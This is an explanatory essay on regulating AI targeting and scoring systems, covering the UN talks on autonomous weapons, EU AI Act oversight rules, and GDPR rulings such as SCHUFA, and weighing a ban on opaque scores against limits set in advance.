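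The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries favoured binding rules within a fairly short time. The United States, Russia and Israel were among those that opposed the proposed approach. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity and pointed out that in October, in a UN General Assembly committee, 163 states had backed negotiations on an instrument. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that existing humanitarian law applies to these weapons until countries agree on something new.

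The definition of an autonomous weapon will matter as much as the legal form. In June 2026, the chair of the expert group issued a draft describing weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening. A state could argue that its weapon falls outside this definition because people chose the type of target in advance. Sari argues that people do part of the identifying and selecting with every autonomous weapon, so the definition should focus on how the operator and the system divide these tasks.

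Software that only recommends targets is further from the definition of an autonomous weapon. In a 2025 paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun compare autonomous weapons with AI decision-support systems, which give people assessments and recommendations but apply no force themselves. Maven, Lavender and the Gospel all fit that description, so long as a person orders the attack. If the missile is an ordinary one, a rule about autonomous weapons would cover neither the missile nor the software that ranked the target. Small Wars Journal cites a report in The New Yorker that a person using Maven needed four clicks to go from identifying a target to destroying it. Because a person made those clicks, the process would fall outside the definition even if the person checked very little.

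The people who plan and approve such a strike still have a duty to verify, whatever tools they use. But requirements for testing, design or supervision that apply only to autonomous weapons would not cover the ranking software. One reason to limit them this way is that a rule covering everything that informs a strike would also cover maps and databases. The HALO Act includes rankings more precisely by referring to prioritising and recommending, but it applies only to weapon systems, so it might not cover a planning tool at headquarters.

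### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act comes closer than the military rules to requiring meaningful review. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, notice faults, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse any output and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

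The Act therefore covers information, skill and authority. It does not explicitly mention time, although it also requires organisations to give overseers the "necessary support". Most of Article 14 concerns what a system's design must make possible, so a bank could buy a compliant system and employ staff who never overrule it. The requirement to be aware of automation bias may also achieve little, because overseers who became more sceptical in general would probably reject more correct outputs too.

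When a system recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces, the Act requires two competent people to confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities. If each reviewer catches 60% of wrong matches and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 1 − 0.4² = 84%. If both see the same blurred image and the same high confidence score, they will tend to make the same mistakes, so the second reviewer adds much less.

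High-risk uses under the EU AI Act include software that sorts job applicants, rates people's creditworthiness or sets priorities for dispatching emergency services. The emergency services category might cover the search drone, if its ranking decides where rescuers go first. Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Act does not apply to a drone used only to rank military targets. If a company sells a version of that drone's software to a police force for ordinary police work, the exclusion does not cover that version.

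The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

### When a score counts as the decision

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already applies to rankings of people. Article 22 prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Exceptions apply when a contract requires such a decision, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

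Companies might try to avoid Article 22 by having one firm calculate the score and another sign the decision. The EU Court of Justice addressed this in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused almost all loan applicants with a low score. The Court also reasoned that otherwise the applicant could not get the score explained, since the bank would be unable to explain it and SCHUFA would have no duty to.

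Under this ruling, a person's signature does not prove that a person made the decision. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities add that human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Genuine review is hard to prove. If bank staff follow the score in 98 of 100 cases, they may be rubber-stamping it, or they may have checked carefully and found it right 98 times. The bank could distinguish the two by planting wrong scores and seeing whether staff catch them.

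In its Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment of February 2025, the Court ruled on what a company must explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step of the calculation would be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

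The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful, not just plausible. The Court suggested that it may be sufficient to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company can produce this kind of counterfactual explanation without being able to interpret the model, so the judgment does not ban opaque models. However, the right to an explanation belongs to the person affected, so a bank clerk who has to approve the score receives one only if the bank passes it on.

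### Barring opaque scores or setting limits in advance

The main dispute is whether a person can lawfully and responsibly rely on a ranking she cannot examine. Some argue that opaque systems should have no part in decisions about killing or similarly grave decisions. Verification means comparing a claim with evidence, and a score of 4.5 gives the approver no evidence to compare. Her approval then adds nothing to the ranking, but she can still be blamed when it is wrong. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

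The ICRC proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people and restricting the rest, so it would not ban all opaque systems. The campaign Stop Killer Robots likewise wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control. Neither proposal clearly covers a recommendation system such as Lavender, although the argument about verification applies to Lavender at least as well.

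The argument for a ban depends on three factual claims. The first is that approvers have no independent evidence, or no time to use it. This is true in some settings but not all, since the child-welfare screeners had families' records and the doctors in the sepsis simulation stopped most of the extreme doses. The second is that tests cannot show how often the system will be wrong where it is used. The third is that people working without the score, or with a readable model, would not do more harm. No public study has compared these options for military targeting.

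Supporters of advance control answer that approving each action was never the only way to control a weapon. The Phalanx gun, which US warships have carried since 1980, can detect, track and shoot at an incoming missile without operator input during the engagement. A person would be too slow to help. Michael made a similar point about a proposed interceptor that would have about 90 seconds to hit a hypersonic missile. On this view, people control a weapon by testing it, choosing the targets it may attack, and limiting the area and time in which it operates, and responsibility lies with the commander who authorises its use and the developers who built it. Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics, told Small Wars Journal that the more autonomous a system is, the more its developers' decisions determine the outcome.

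This position also depends on four conditions. The tests must resemble actual use, including attempts by an opponent to fool the system. The limits must hold even when the system's own estimates are wrong. Circumstances must not change much before the limits expire. Someone must also have the power to refuse deployment and be accountable for a bad decision. Phalanx meets the first three conditions unusually well because it mostly fires at missiles and aircraft in places with few civilians. A weapon that looks for fighters in a city does not, since a fighter and a civilian can look alike and people keep moving.

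Reviewing each action can catch errors that limits set in advance allow. Suppose tests find that 1% of proposals within the limits are wrong, and a reviewer stops 60% of wrong proposals and 10% of right ones. Her review lowers the error rate from 1% to about 0.45%, but she also stops 99 right proposals in every 1,000 proposals she reviews. Then families move into the area, and 20% of proposals become wrong. Without review, the error rate is 20%. With the same reviewer it is 10%, which is still very high. But if she sees only the score, and the score has not changed, she will stop wrong and right proposals equally often, and the rate will stay at 20%.

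Case-by-case review is most valuable when conditions may change after testing and the reviewer has a separate way to notice. Lawmakers could make a human approval requirement more specific by requiring someone to confirm before an attack, using a source other than the ranking, that the target is still what the planners thought it was. If there is too little time for that check, human approval does not strengthen the case for the system, which rests entirely on its tests and limits.
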